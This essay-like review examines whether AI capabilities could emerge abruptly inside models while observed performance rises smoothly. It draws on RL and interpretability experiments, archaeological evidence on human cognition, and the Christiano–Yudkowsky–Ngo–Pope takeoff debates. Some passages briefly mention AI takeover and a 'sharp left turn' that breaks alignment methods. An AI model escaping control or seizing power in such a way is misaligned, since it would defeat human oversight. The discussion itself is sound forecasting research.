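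Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by building a small artificial language and training a model on it from scratch. The model learned rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to a target letter. Some strings needed so many steps that a solution written one rule at a time could not fit in 256 tokens.

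On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model solved many within 16. It had learned shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, because "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that these shortcuts were valid. Individual steps came to dominate first, and shortcuts overtook them only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

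They found something similar in a language model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it was tested on four groups of 40 problems that were too long for single steps, and it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before that training, it had rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a simplification that was neither demonstrated nor required in training, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

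This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a method the model didn't have. But the token limit determined which problems counted as hard, so the base model might have solved more of them with more tokens. It lacked a shorter method, and whether gaining one counts as a new ability depends on whether the limit matters. In practice it usually does, because a method that is too inefficient is useless.

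Cai and colleagues expanded what models could solve with three rounds of training. In each round, they chose 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability or just beyond it, trained the model on worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning alone had lacked successful attempts to learn from on these problems, and a few dozen examples were enough for it to start learning.

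These experiments, all on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, suggest that reinforcement learning usually makes existing abilities more reliable, but can combine simpler skills into new methods if the model already has the right skills. When a reasoning model performs much better than its base model, the improvement may therefore come from an ability that built up during earlier training, or from new methods. Telling these apart requires at least a comparison with what the base model can do when given many attempts and enough room for long answers.

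### Mechanisms that wait for other parts

More attempts and better prompts do not help if part of the ability is missing. For example, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that attention heads recording the previous token develop before the induction heads that use this information. Until the induction heads form, the earlier heads can do little to help the model copy text.

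Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a longer delay in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. About 20,000 steps into training, some attention heads abruptly specialised in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Scores on a grammar test rose sharply only about 10,000 steps later. When the researchers suppressed this specialisation during training, the model did not develop normal grammatical ability, which suggests that the ability depended on it.

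Even so, the structure's formation could be detected from outside, because the model's loss dropped steeply at the same time. The delay was specifically in the model's grammar, which improved after a gap, and as suddenly as the structure had formed.

Language models learn facts in a similar order. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. Performance stayed on a plateau while attention circuits for recalling facts formed, and the models then learned the details of individual people. The circuits came before the improvement in performance by about the length of the plateau, which was longer when there were more people to learn about. They were of little use until the models had stored facts to recall.

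Kendiukhov describes a related pattern in how trained models learn new facts. A rough, inefficient circuit forms quickly and its overall structure stabilises, then training improves the calculations within it much more slowly. New facts related to something the model already knows fit into circuits more efficiently than completely unfamiliar ones. Performance can therefore improve slowly after an abrupt change in structure, even when no large part is missing, because the new mechanism still needs refining.

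Abdulsalam and colleagues tested more directly what an ability requires by changing how their model first learned the artificial language. In one version, steps that shortened a string often followed each other. In another, such steps were about equally common but more scattered. After the same reinforcement learning, the second model developed far fewer valid shortcuts. The model needed practice in using several rules in a row as well as knowledge of each one, and a test of single rules would not have revealed this difference between the models.

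### When the slowest input sets the pace

A missing complement can turn an abrupt change in ability into a gradual change in output. Suppose a system's output equals the lowest of three inputs, one of which is a core ability. The core ability jumps from 2 to 10, while the other two inputs start at 3 and rise by 1 a year.

| Time | Core | Each other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the jump | 2 | 3 | 2 |
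| Just after the jump | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 year later | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years later | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 years later | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 years later | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The core instantly improves by 8 units, but output rises by only 1 at first, then climbs steadily for seven years until the other inputs have caught up. This gradual rise does not come from averaging, so an observer could find the jump only by measuring the core itself or supplying the missing inputs.

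If the core had already been rising by 1 a year, output would have been too. By AI Impacts' measure, the jump would put the core 8 years ahead of its trend but output only 1 year ahead. It would be easy to mistake a step that small for noise.

The example also shows why it is risky to infer a hidden core from steady progress. If the core had kept rising by 1 a year without jumping, output after seven years would have been 9 instead of 10, so almost all of the climb would have happened without the jump.

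A core might be easier to detect if it helped to improve its complements. If the other inputs began to rise by 2 each year after the jump, output would reach 10 in three and a half years. The output curve would bend upwards, much as in the version of Ruthenis's argument where general intelligence changes the growth rate first.

Taking the lowest input is an extreme assumption, because it means that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. If output were instead the cube root of the three inputs multiplied together, the same jump would raise it from 2.6 to 4.5, a 71 percent increase that would be hard to miss. The argument for a hidden core therefore depends on how far a system can substitute one ability for another. For example, a model with better reasoning might work around a poor memory by taking notes, but better reasoning could not supply a measurement that nobody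 had made.

### When the lag would be short

The lag shrinks if the complements are already in surplus. If both were at 12 when the core jumped, output would rise from 2 to 10 immediately, as in Ruthenis's agency overhang.

Whether a complement is already available when the core forms depends partly on the kind of complement. Developers can give a model more tokens or a new software tool almost immediately. Other complements take years, as when factories had to reorganise before they could make full use of electric motors. Experiments might delay a model that needs new experimental data, however quickly its core formed.

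Developers now routinely apply reinforcement learning to new base models, so an ability that this training can bring out need not stay latent for long. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, about 86 percent of the strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 training steps. An ability hidden only by the answer format would have shown up almost at once, but one that needed an unusual prompt or an untried kind of training could stay hidden much longer.

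A surplus also makes it harder to say what caused a jump. If the core and one other input were already at 10, raising the last input from 3 to 10 would make output jump without any change in the core. Outsiders might think a new core had just formed, when someone had only lengthened the model's answers or given it a missing tool.

The complements for different tasks are unlikely to arrive together. A new core might have everything it needs for programming but lack the equipment and data for laboratory work. Performance would then jump on some tasks and lag on others. Average performance across tasks would rise as the missing complements arrived, so lag and aggregation could together produce a smoother curve than either would alone.

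## What the archaeological record says about human abilities and their delay

Ruthenis pointed out that people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. If those people could already have learned to farm and write, the lag between ability and results was very long. People dispute what the human case implies for AI, and archaeologists still disagree about when the underlying abilities formed, whether they formed suddenly and what delayed their results.

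### From stone flakes to writing

The hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), their brains grew over the past three million years from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, similar to a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. Visible culture also changed:

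| Years ago | Earliest clear evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Flaked stone tools |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools, mostly sharp flakes struck from a stone core |
| 1.75 million | Acheulean tools, such as hand axes worked on both faces |
| 780,000 | Controlled fire |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures |
| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens*, and Levallois flaking, in which the toolmaker shapes the core in advance |
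| 100,000 | Pierced shell beads |
| 80,000 | Engraved plaques |
| 11,000 | Farming |
| 5,000 | Writing |

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) gives the dates for tools and fire, and *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014) gives those for beads and plaques. The date for our species comes from *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* (2026). Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote the view that everyone lived mainly by hunting and gathering until 11,000 years ago.

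On these dates, about 200,000 years passed between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first beads, and almost 90,000 more before farming. In 2014, Bolhuis and colleagues put the origin of our species only 200,000 years ago. The earlier origin date used here doubles the estimated delay before beads, and finding an older bead would shorten it.

The oldest find shows only that a behaviour had begun by then. Key estimates from the pattern of known sites that Oldowan toolmaking began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago, at least 250,000 years before the oldest site. Missing evidence may therefore explain part of any delay between anatomy and culture, especially since wood, hide and body paint rarely survive.

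### A larger brain or a different one?

If a cognitive change came first, the brain is an obvious place to look for it. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 hominin skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They used 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain ages, body weights and ancestry. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species. They concluded that the record does not fit brief bursts separated by long periods without change.

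*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that brain size often stayed the same for long periods. The average over all hominins could still have risen if larger-brained species survived more often, a possibility that *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) also raises. The average could then look smooth even though no single species changed much. Püschel and colleagues' analysis is better suited to this question because it separates change within species from differences between them, though few species have left many skulls.

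Brain size is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres but made sophisticated tools.

A brain might also change in construction without changing much in size. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reviewed a new way of counting brain cells, in which researchers break down tissue into a uniform suspension and count the cell nuclei. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. The cerebral cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but has only 19 percent of its neurons, a similar share to other mammals.

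Primates generally pack neurons into less space than rodents do. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would be about 35 times as large, but a primate brain would be only 10 or 11 times as large. In a later review, *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain as a Scaled-Up Primate Brain*, Herculano-Houzel (2013) estimated that a rodent brain as heavy as a human one would have just 12 billion neurons. The estimates for chimpanzees and gorillas are 28 billion and 33 billion.

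Herculano-Houzel also applied the primate rule to fossil skulls and estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and the earlier *Homo heidelbergensis*. If the number of neurons is what matters, other species had reached the modern level long before anyone made beads. These estimates assume that extinct hominins followed the same rule as living primates, so they cannot confirm it.

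*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) finds that the human brain is exceptionally large for our body size and that its evolution accelerated. This is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's counts, because a brain can be unusually large for its body and still have the usual number of neurons for a brain of that size. Herculano-Houzel doubts that the comparison with body size means much, since capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas but perform worse on cognitive tests.

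Neuron counts make a wholly new kind of brain less likely, but they do not show how the neurons connect. According to Key, new features of the frontal lobe appeared after 1.7 million years ago, and features like those of *Homo sapiens* appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 780,000 to 130,000 years ago. Both changes came well before the beads.

### A revolution 50,000 years ago, or a slow assembly?

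Archaeologists use the term behavioural modernity for the art, ornament, complex tools and social organisation found among recent hunter-gatherers. *The revolution that wasn't* (McBrearty and Brooks, 2000) describes a "human revolution" model in which these behaviours appeared suddenly across Africa, Europe and Asia 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. The model's supporters attribute the change to a cognitive advance, perhaps a reorganised brain and the beginning of language. On this view, the mechanism arose late and quickly changed behaviour.

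The MIT course notes quote a version of the model in which fully modern behaviour began in Africa about 50,000 years ago. Its author would accept an earlier date only if large numbers of highly patterned objects were found in deep, sealed layers. This standard sensibly guards against reading meaning into stray scratches. But a small population that seldom made ornaments would fail the test, so the test shows when symbols became common rather than when people first became able to make them.

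McBrearty and Brooks argued that the parts of modern behaviour appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and in widely separated places. They dated the first signs to 250,000 to 300,000 years ago, when the tools of the African Middle Stone Age also appeared. On their account, people assembled modern behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents.

The beads and plaques support McBrearty and Brooks, because they predate the supposed revolution by 30,000 years or more. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't* describes similar evidence from the archaeologist John Shea, who makes stone tools himself and saw nothing primitive in 195,000-year-old tools from Ethiopia. However, tools are weaker evidence of symbolic thought than beads. Bolhuis and colleagues exclude them altogether, arguing that people can pass on toolmaking by imitation.

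### Counting the techniques in a stone tool

Stone tools are better evidence of cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the one before, until people rely on techniques that no one could have invented alone. Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date its beginning by studying the complexity of stone tools over 3.3 million years.

*A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* covers 100 archaeological sites and records which of 33 possible procedural units each technology used. A procedural unit is a distinct technique used to make a tool, such as preparing the surface where the next blow will land. Each technique counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it.

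For comparison, they examined what is possible without cumulative culture: tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by inexperienced people, and flakes struck at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) summarises the results:

| Period | Procedural units | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it |
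| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlaps or slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Mostly well above it |

Cumulative culture would then be at least 300,000 years older than our species. The ability behind it would have existed by that date but could be much older, since hominins may have been able to build on each other's techniques long before they did so enough to exceed the baseline.

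The apparent acceleration is less certain, because more sites survive from recent periods and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex tool. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, an earlier dissertation covering 1,197 sets of finds, Paige (2022) warned that this imbalance and uncertain site ages could affect the date of any speed-up. Paige also put cumulative culture much earlier, by about two million years ago, because some tools from that time were already more complex than random flaking was likely to produce. Paige found no difference in complexity between the tools of Neanderthals and those of modern humans of the same era, which suggests that their common ancestor already had the ability.

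In Paige and Perreault's count, the complexity of toolmaking barely rises above the baseline during the Acheulean, the long period in which hominins made hand axes. Other measures make the Acheulean look like a larger step. In research described by Emory University (2021), scientists recorded the actions of toolmaking and replaced repeated patterns with rules, much as a computer compresses a file. By this and other measures, making a hand axe was about twice as complex as making a simple flake.

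### How a delay can arise without a cognitive change

Culture can also stay simple because a population is small. Suppose that five people in an isolated group know a technique, and each has a 50 percent chance of failing to pass it on. The group loses the technique if all five fail, which happens in about 3 percent of generations, so a technique lasts 32 generations on average. If the group invents something new once every ten generations, its stock of techniques settles at

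$$K = \frac{\text{inventions per generation}}{\text{chance of losing each technique}} = \frac{0.1}{1/32} \approx 3$$

If the population doubles, ten people know each technique and inventions come twice as often. The chance of losing a technique falls to 1 in 1,024, and the stock of techniques settles at about 205. This threshold effect occurs without anyone becoming cleverer.

The larger group would acquire the 205 techniques slowly, gaining at most one every five generations. At 25 to 30 years per generation, it would need roughly 26,000 to 31,000 years to acquire even two-thirds of them. Culture would therefore change slowly while the population was small and accumulate gradually once it had grown.

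This example exaggerates the effect, because real groups are less isolated and neighbours can reintroduce a lost technique. But some knowledge is very hard to recover. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it safe, but someone who skipped part of the process might taste nothing wrong and still suffer serious harm over the years.

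According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, experiments support the idea that population size affects whether groups keep a complex technology, but they do not test whether a larger population makes technology more complex over time. The archaeological evidence is also ambiguous. In southern Africa, people made finely worked Still Bay stone points from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago and then stopped. A permanent cognitive advance would not explain why they stopped, but a shrinking population or a change in what people needed could. Paige's work on later periods in Arizona and the Pacific islands suggests that people often changed their tools quickly to suit new circumstances.

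Biology and culture may also have changed each other. Key describes a possible loop in which better tools and hunting gave hominins richer food, which supported larger brains, which made more complex hunting possible. Such a loop could produce a long, accelerating rise in brain size and cultural complexity without a single starting event.

### One mutation for language?

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky have made the most definite claim that a mechanism appeared suddenly. They argue that human syntax depends on an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a set. It can combine "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then add "ate" to get {ate, {the, apples}}. Because Merge can work on its own results, it can build sentences of any length.

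Bolhuis and colleagues, who include both linguists, also propose a lag. They think the potential for symbolic thought arose with our species but remained unexpressed until a cultural stimulus, probably language, brought it out. Language, they say, arrived in "a single, rapid, emergent event". They cite as evidence that no other species has shown comparable syntax, that the ability seems the same in all human populations, and that technology began to change faster only after symbolic objects appeared.

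In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky suggested that a small rewiring of the brain produced Merge, probably through one mutation. Their main reasons were that a series of small steps cannot lead to an unlimited number of sentences and that there was too little time for several mutations.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a huge reproductive advantage, and asked how likely such a mutation was to occur and then spread. If carriers have on average $1+s$ times as many children as other people, one new mutation eventually spreads to everyone with a probability of about

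$$P_{\text{spread}} \approx 1 - e^{-2s/(2+s)}$$

Large advantages are rare. In the model, the share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least $s$ is $e^{-30s}$.

| Advantage | Helpful mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of children is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10 percent, but this does not make up for its extreme rarity. When de Boer and colleagues simulated a total advantage of 100 percent, that advantage almost always came from several mutations, usually including some that gave 10 to 40 percent each. Several mutations could spread at the same time, so the short period did not favour a single one.

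The figure of 30 is based on a small set of experiments on viruses. The data suggested 37 to 53, but De Boer and colleagues chose a lower figure to be generous to large mutations. Nobody knows the figure for humans. The result also depends on the size of the advantage. By the same formula, a mutation with only a 10 percent advantage would be unremarkable. The model therefore counts strongly against a single mutation with an enormous benefit, but much less against one that helped modestly at first and became important later.

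Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, questioned the argument that Merge cannot come in parts. They argued that even if a mind either has an operation or lacks it, the brain circuits that carry it out may need many genetic changes. They knew of no case in which a single mutation had produced a new behaviour. As an illustration, they suggested that people might have gained the ability to combine separate items before the ability to move part of a phrase, as in "what boys eat". Boeckx also co-wrote the modelling paper, so the two critiques are not independent.

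Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, replied that both abilities follow automatically from Merge, so evolving them separately would be more complicated. They added that even simple questions such as "where are you going" involve moving words. This is a fair criticism of the two-step illustration, but they conceded the broader point that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history. They also agreed that many steps came before Merge, while maintaining that Merge itself came in one. Many mutations could thus have prepared the brain before Merge began to work, but neither side has identified the genes or a fossil trace that would date it.

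### What the record rules out

The beads and plaques rule out a sudden, worldwide beginning of all modern behaviour 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. A smaller cognitive change at that time might still have made symbols more common, but population growth could have done the same.

The record also makes it very unlikely that humans had to evolve a new ability before they could farm or write. Human populations began to separate long before either practice existed, yet children from any of them can learn to read and to farm. It is far more plausible that their common ancestors already had the necessary abilities than that each population evolved them separately. Humans therefore had these abilities for at least tens of thousands of years before using them to farm or write, whatever one thinks about Merge or the date of cumulative culture.

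This is strong evidence of a lag but not of an abrupt beginning. The finds fit a rapid change in the brain between 300,000 and 100,000 years ago, but they also fit a gradual change, or an ability inherited from a much older species that began to show only when populations grew. Ancient DNA might help to distinguish between these possibilities, but Key notes that almost none is available from the relevant Stone Age populations.

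## Whether the human case carries over to AI

The best-known argument from human evolution to AI compares people with chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but their achievements are vastly different. On this argument, some fairly small change must have carried our ancestors across a threshold, and AI may have such a threshold too.

*General intelligence*, an online article, notes that humans share 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, but can learn far more kinds of things. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers with an instinct for building dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts for humans and chimpanzees also differ by a factor of about three.

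AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that similarity between two people's brains doesn't prove that the step from one to the other is short. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but AI became more capable than a dead brain years ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon overtake living people. Similarly, a broken rocket car can be fixed in an afternoon because almost all of the design work is already in it.

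This objection is weaker against the chimpanzee argument, because a chimpanzee is not an impaired human. Evolution had to produce every change that separates us from our common ancestor, and it did so in a few million years. The argument therefore depends more on how fast the changes happened than on how similar the brains are. However, it compares the achievements of a whole civilisation with those of animals that inherit very little culture from earlier generations, so some of the gap may not come from differences between individual brains.

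### A threshold without a new mechanism

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the two brains have the same parts, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. They acknowledge some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans, but consider size the main difference. Our ancestors' brains became slightly larger and better one step at a time, and an enormous gap in ability still opened.

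This is a threshold effect, like a nuclear chain reaction that dies out with slightly too little uranium and runs away with a little more. Unlike Ruthenis's all-or-nothing core, it requires no new mechanism. For AI, it predicts gradual change inside the models and a sudden change in what they can do, which is the reverse of what Ruthenis's weak core predicts.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what took our ancestors over the threshold. It may have been communication, the ability to grasp abstract concepts, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of abilities that each had to become good enough. A mixture would work like the circuit that Singh and colleagues studied, in which three gradually improving parts together produced a sudden jump.

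They also do not know how far AI is from a threshold. A model three or four times larger might cross one, or crossing one might take a new architecture and a decade of research. They note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, equivalent to repeating the increase from a chimpanzee's brain size to ours five to six times. Parameters are only loosely comparable to brain size, but clearly not every such increase produces a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

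The thresholds for AI may also differ from ours. Language and science may have transformed human life when they arrived, but AI models had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Today's models may instead lack abilities our ancestors already had, such as long-term memory and continuous learning. If a developer added a missing ability, performance could jump because the other necessary abilities were already there. The mechanism would then change abruptly too, as in Ruthenis's agency overhang.

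### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already questioned the inference. "Takeoff" is the passage of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano explains the gap by arguing that evolution favours whatever helps an individual to reproduce now, and that an individual gains little by passing on knowledge. On his account, evolution had not been selecting for technology, science or culture, so chimpanzees may be a few simple changes away from being much better at culture.

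Suppose evolution can improve a skill by one unit every 10,000 years, but the skill is useless to individuals for the first three million years. A graph of the skill would show a long flat line and then a steep rise once selection began, even though the skill itself has no threshold.

Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to grow fairly steadily, but thought qualities that nobody was optimising might still jump. He accepted that skills often appear suddenly during the training of a single network, but did not expect this in the field as a whole. His view allows mechanisms to change abruptly while overall performance rises gradually.

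Christiano also expected that if general-purpose reasoning is so valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible. It would then arrive in a weak form and improve in public view. This resembles Ruthenis's weak core, except that Christiano expected people to notice and use the early version. His argument is the clearest case in this debate for an abrupt change in mechanism with a gradual effect.

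Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. In a later written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he described AI that doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months and again after three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a year without a break in the curve. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still thought there was about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

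*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response to Christiano, argues that evolution's small steps count against his view. If small steps produced a rapid rise in intelligence, there must be points where a small change greatly increases intelligence. Developers who look for the steepest improvement are more likely to reach such a point than evolution, which wanders. Developers also optimise substitutes for intelligence, such as scores on narrow tasks, so intelligence itself could still jump. But a commenter pointed out that evolution may have begun to select for intelligence very late and then made fast, continuous progress, which would explain the rapid rise without any such points.

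In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky objected that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so if people gained so many abilities at once, some small addition to an ape's brain must have improved all of them. He illustrated this by supposing that chimpanzees already had perception, a store of concepts and several kinds of memory, and that adding reflection produced a human. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of our effect on the environment. This version predicts an abrupt change in both mechanism and ability. It concerns what a small change can do once it is found, so it does not depend on what evolution was selecting for.

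Yudkowsky nevertheless expected economic output to stay on trend until AI took over. Regulation and slow adoption would limit the benefits of better AI, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when approval takes months. If we measure visible capability by economic output, even his view has the mechanism changing abruptly while visible capability grows smoothly, as long as other people control how AI is used.

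The two also disagreed less about general-purpose reasoning than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that such reasoning would first appear in a system weaker than a human. But the system's developers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power, while an ape could not expand its brain in this way. They disagreed largely about how long the system would remain weaker than a human.

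The human case cannot settle that, because there is no agreed way to convert evolutionary time into AI time. Yudkowsky noted that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, and suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a month. If AI development takes 25 years, a month is the same fraction of it as 10,000 years is of three million years of brain growth, about one part in 300. Measured against four billion years of life instead, the equivalent would be about half an hour.

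### Simple changes that nobody makes

Christiano's argument depends on developers finding the simple improvements that evolution overlooked. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split this assumption into two claims and estimated the probability of each. He gave a 50 percent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI.

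If Christiano's argument needs both answers to be yes, and the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is only 15 percent. But developers could miss a few such changes and still make steady progress, so the argument may hold without an unqualified yes. Ngo called the estimates very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gave 40 percent to the explanation that culture is not very useful without better general and social skills. Copying illustrates why. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, an average of $1/(1-p)$ people will have it, counting the inventor. A commenter applied the same geometric series to Ruthenis's chains of ideas.

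| Chance of copying correctly | Average length of chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the length of the chain, so a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. This would be another gradual change in mechanism with a sudden effect. The effect on culture as a whole might be more gradual, though, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species might copy well enough to pass on nut cracking long before it could pass on net weaving.

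Ngo put 45 percent probability on the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not select directly for cultural skills. Language needs a speaker and a listener, but speakers may lie and listeners may never return the favour, so it would be hard for culture to get started even if it would eventually help everyone. Ngo had doubts, because chimpanzees do help each other and altruism can begin among relatives. But he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. If so, human ability might have developed smoothly had evolution selected for those skills more directly.

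The remaining 15 percent went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before other skills are in place. For example, an infant's ability to learn language may build on general abilities that evolved earlier. AI performance on an important skill might then jump after a long period of building the right foundations, even if developers had been aiming for that skill all along.

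The question about developers is harder to answer from biology. Ngo doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas too. They largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described the limits of early ones. Today's developers also leave most of the detailed design to training, which they understand poorly, and may reward skills that are easy to measure, hoping that more general ability will follow. Training could then miss something for the same reasons evolution did.

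How much an overlooked idea improves performance when researchers find it depends on whether it adds to the contribution of computing power or multiplies it. Suppose computing power contributes 10 units of performance and a new idea would add 5. If the idea always adds 5 units, and researchers find it only after computing power's contribution has grown to 1,000 units, it improves performance by half a percent. But if the idea raises computing power's contribution by half, finding it at that point adds 500 units at once.

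Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved towards the second case as researchers relied less on specialist knowledge. If so, an important method found early would be weak at first and improve gradually as computing power grew, while the same method found late would produce a jump in performance. The mechanism would change abruptly either way, but the size of the initial effect would depend on how much computing power was available when the method was found.

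Even if a discovery came late, human workers could make its effects more gradual. Ngo noted that an animal has to be well-rounded to survive, whereas people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. An AI with one major weakness could therefore be useful long before it could do a whole job alone, and its economic value would rise more smoothly than its independent ability.

### Learning that dies with the learner

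Pope argues in the April 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump came from a bottleneck that AI training does not have. A sharp left turn is a sudden increase in an AI's general ability that also breaks the methods that had kept it aligned.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die, leaving only a slight change in the species' genes. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for every evolutionary one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it could through evolution alone. This speedup could have happened while individual brains improved smoothly.

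AI training does not throw away learning on this scale. Each update to a model builds on the previous ones, so *A lens on the sharp left turn* compares Pope's picture of training to a single, continuous lifetime. Developers train many new models from scratch, but each leading model takes far more computing power to train than the one before. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took only about 11 percent as much as the newest one, so recovering all of that work would bring a far smaller speed-up than the human one.

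Pope therefore expects larger models and better algorithms to bring continuous improvement, with no untapped capability that culture could suddenly unlock. On this view, both mechanism and performance would change gradually. He allows that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, such as through AI that does AI research or gathers its own training data. Progress could then accelerate sharply around the time AI contributed more to research than people did.

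The argument is weakest in claiming that culture alone explains the human jump, because other animals have culture too. *The burgeoning reach of animal culture* (Whiten, 2021) describes traditions passed on by learning in all major classes of vertebrates, and possibly in insects. If the ability to pass on learning were enough, many species should have made a similar jump. Heyes writes in *Culture* that learning from others is widespread among animals, but that it more rarely produces improvement over generations.

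Pope answers that other animals already pass on as much as their young can learn. If the young can learn at most ten skills from their elders, every generation starts with the same ten. People who also began with ten skills, but could learn all the old ones and add one per generation, would have 110 after a hundred generations. This explains why transmission without accumulation changes so little, but not why only humans escaped the limit.

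The implications for AI depend on that missing explanation. If the capacity to pass on knowledge grew gradually until knowledge began to accumulate, the human case was a threshold effect that AI training has probably bypassed. If an invention such as symbolic language suddenly made existing brains far better at sharing what they knew, comparable inventions could still occur in AI. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what happened, but archaeologists still disagree about when language began and whether it appeared suddenly.

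Sharing ideas is also only one part of cultural progress. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Pope discusses sharing but says little about selecting and building. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense.

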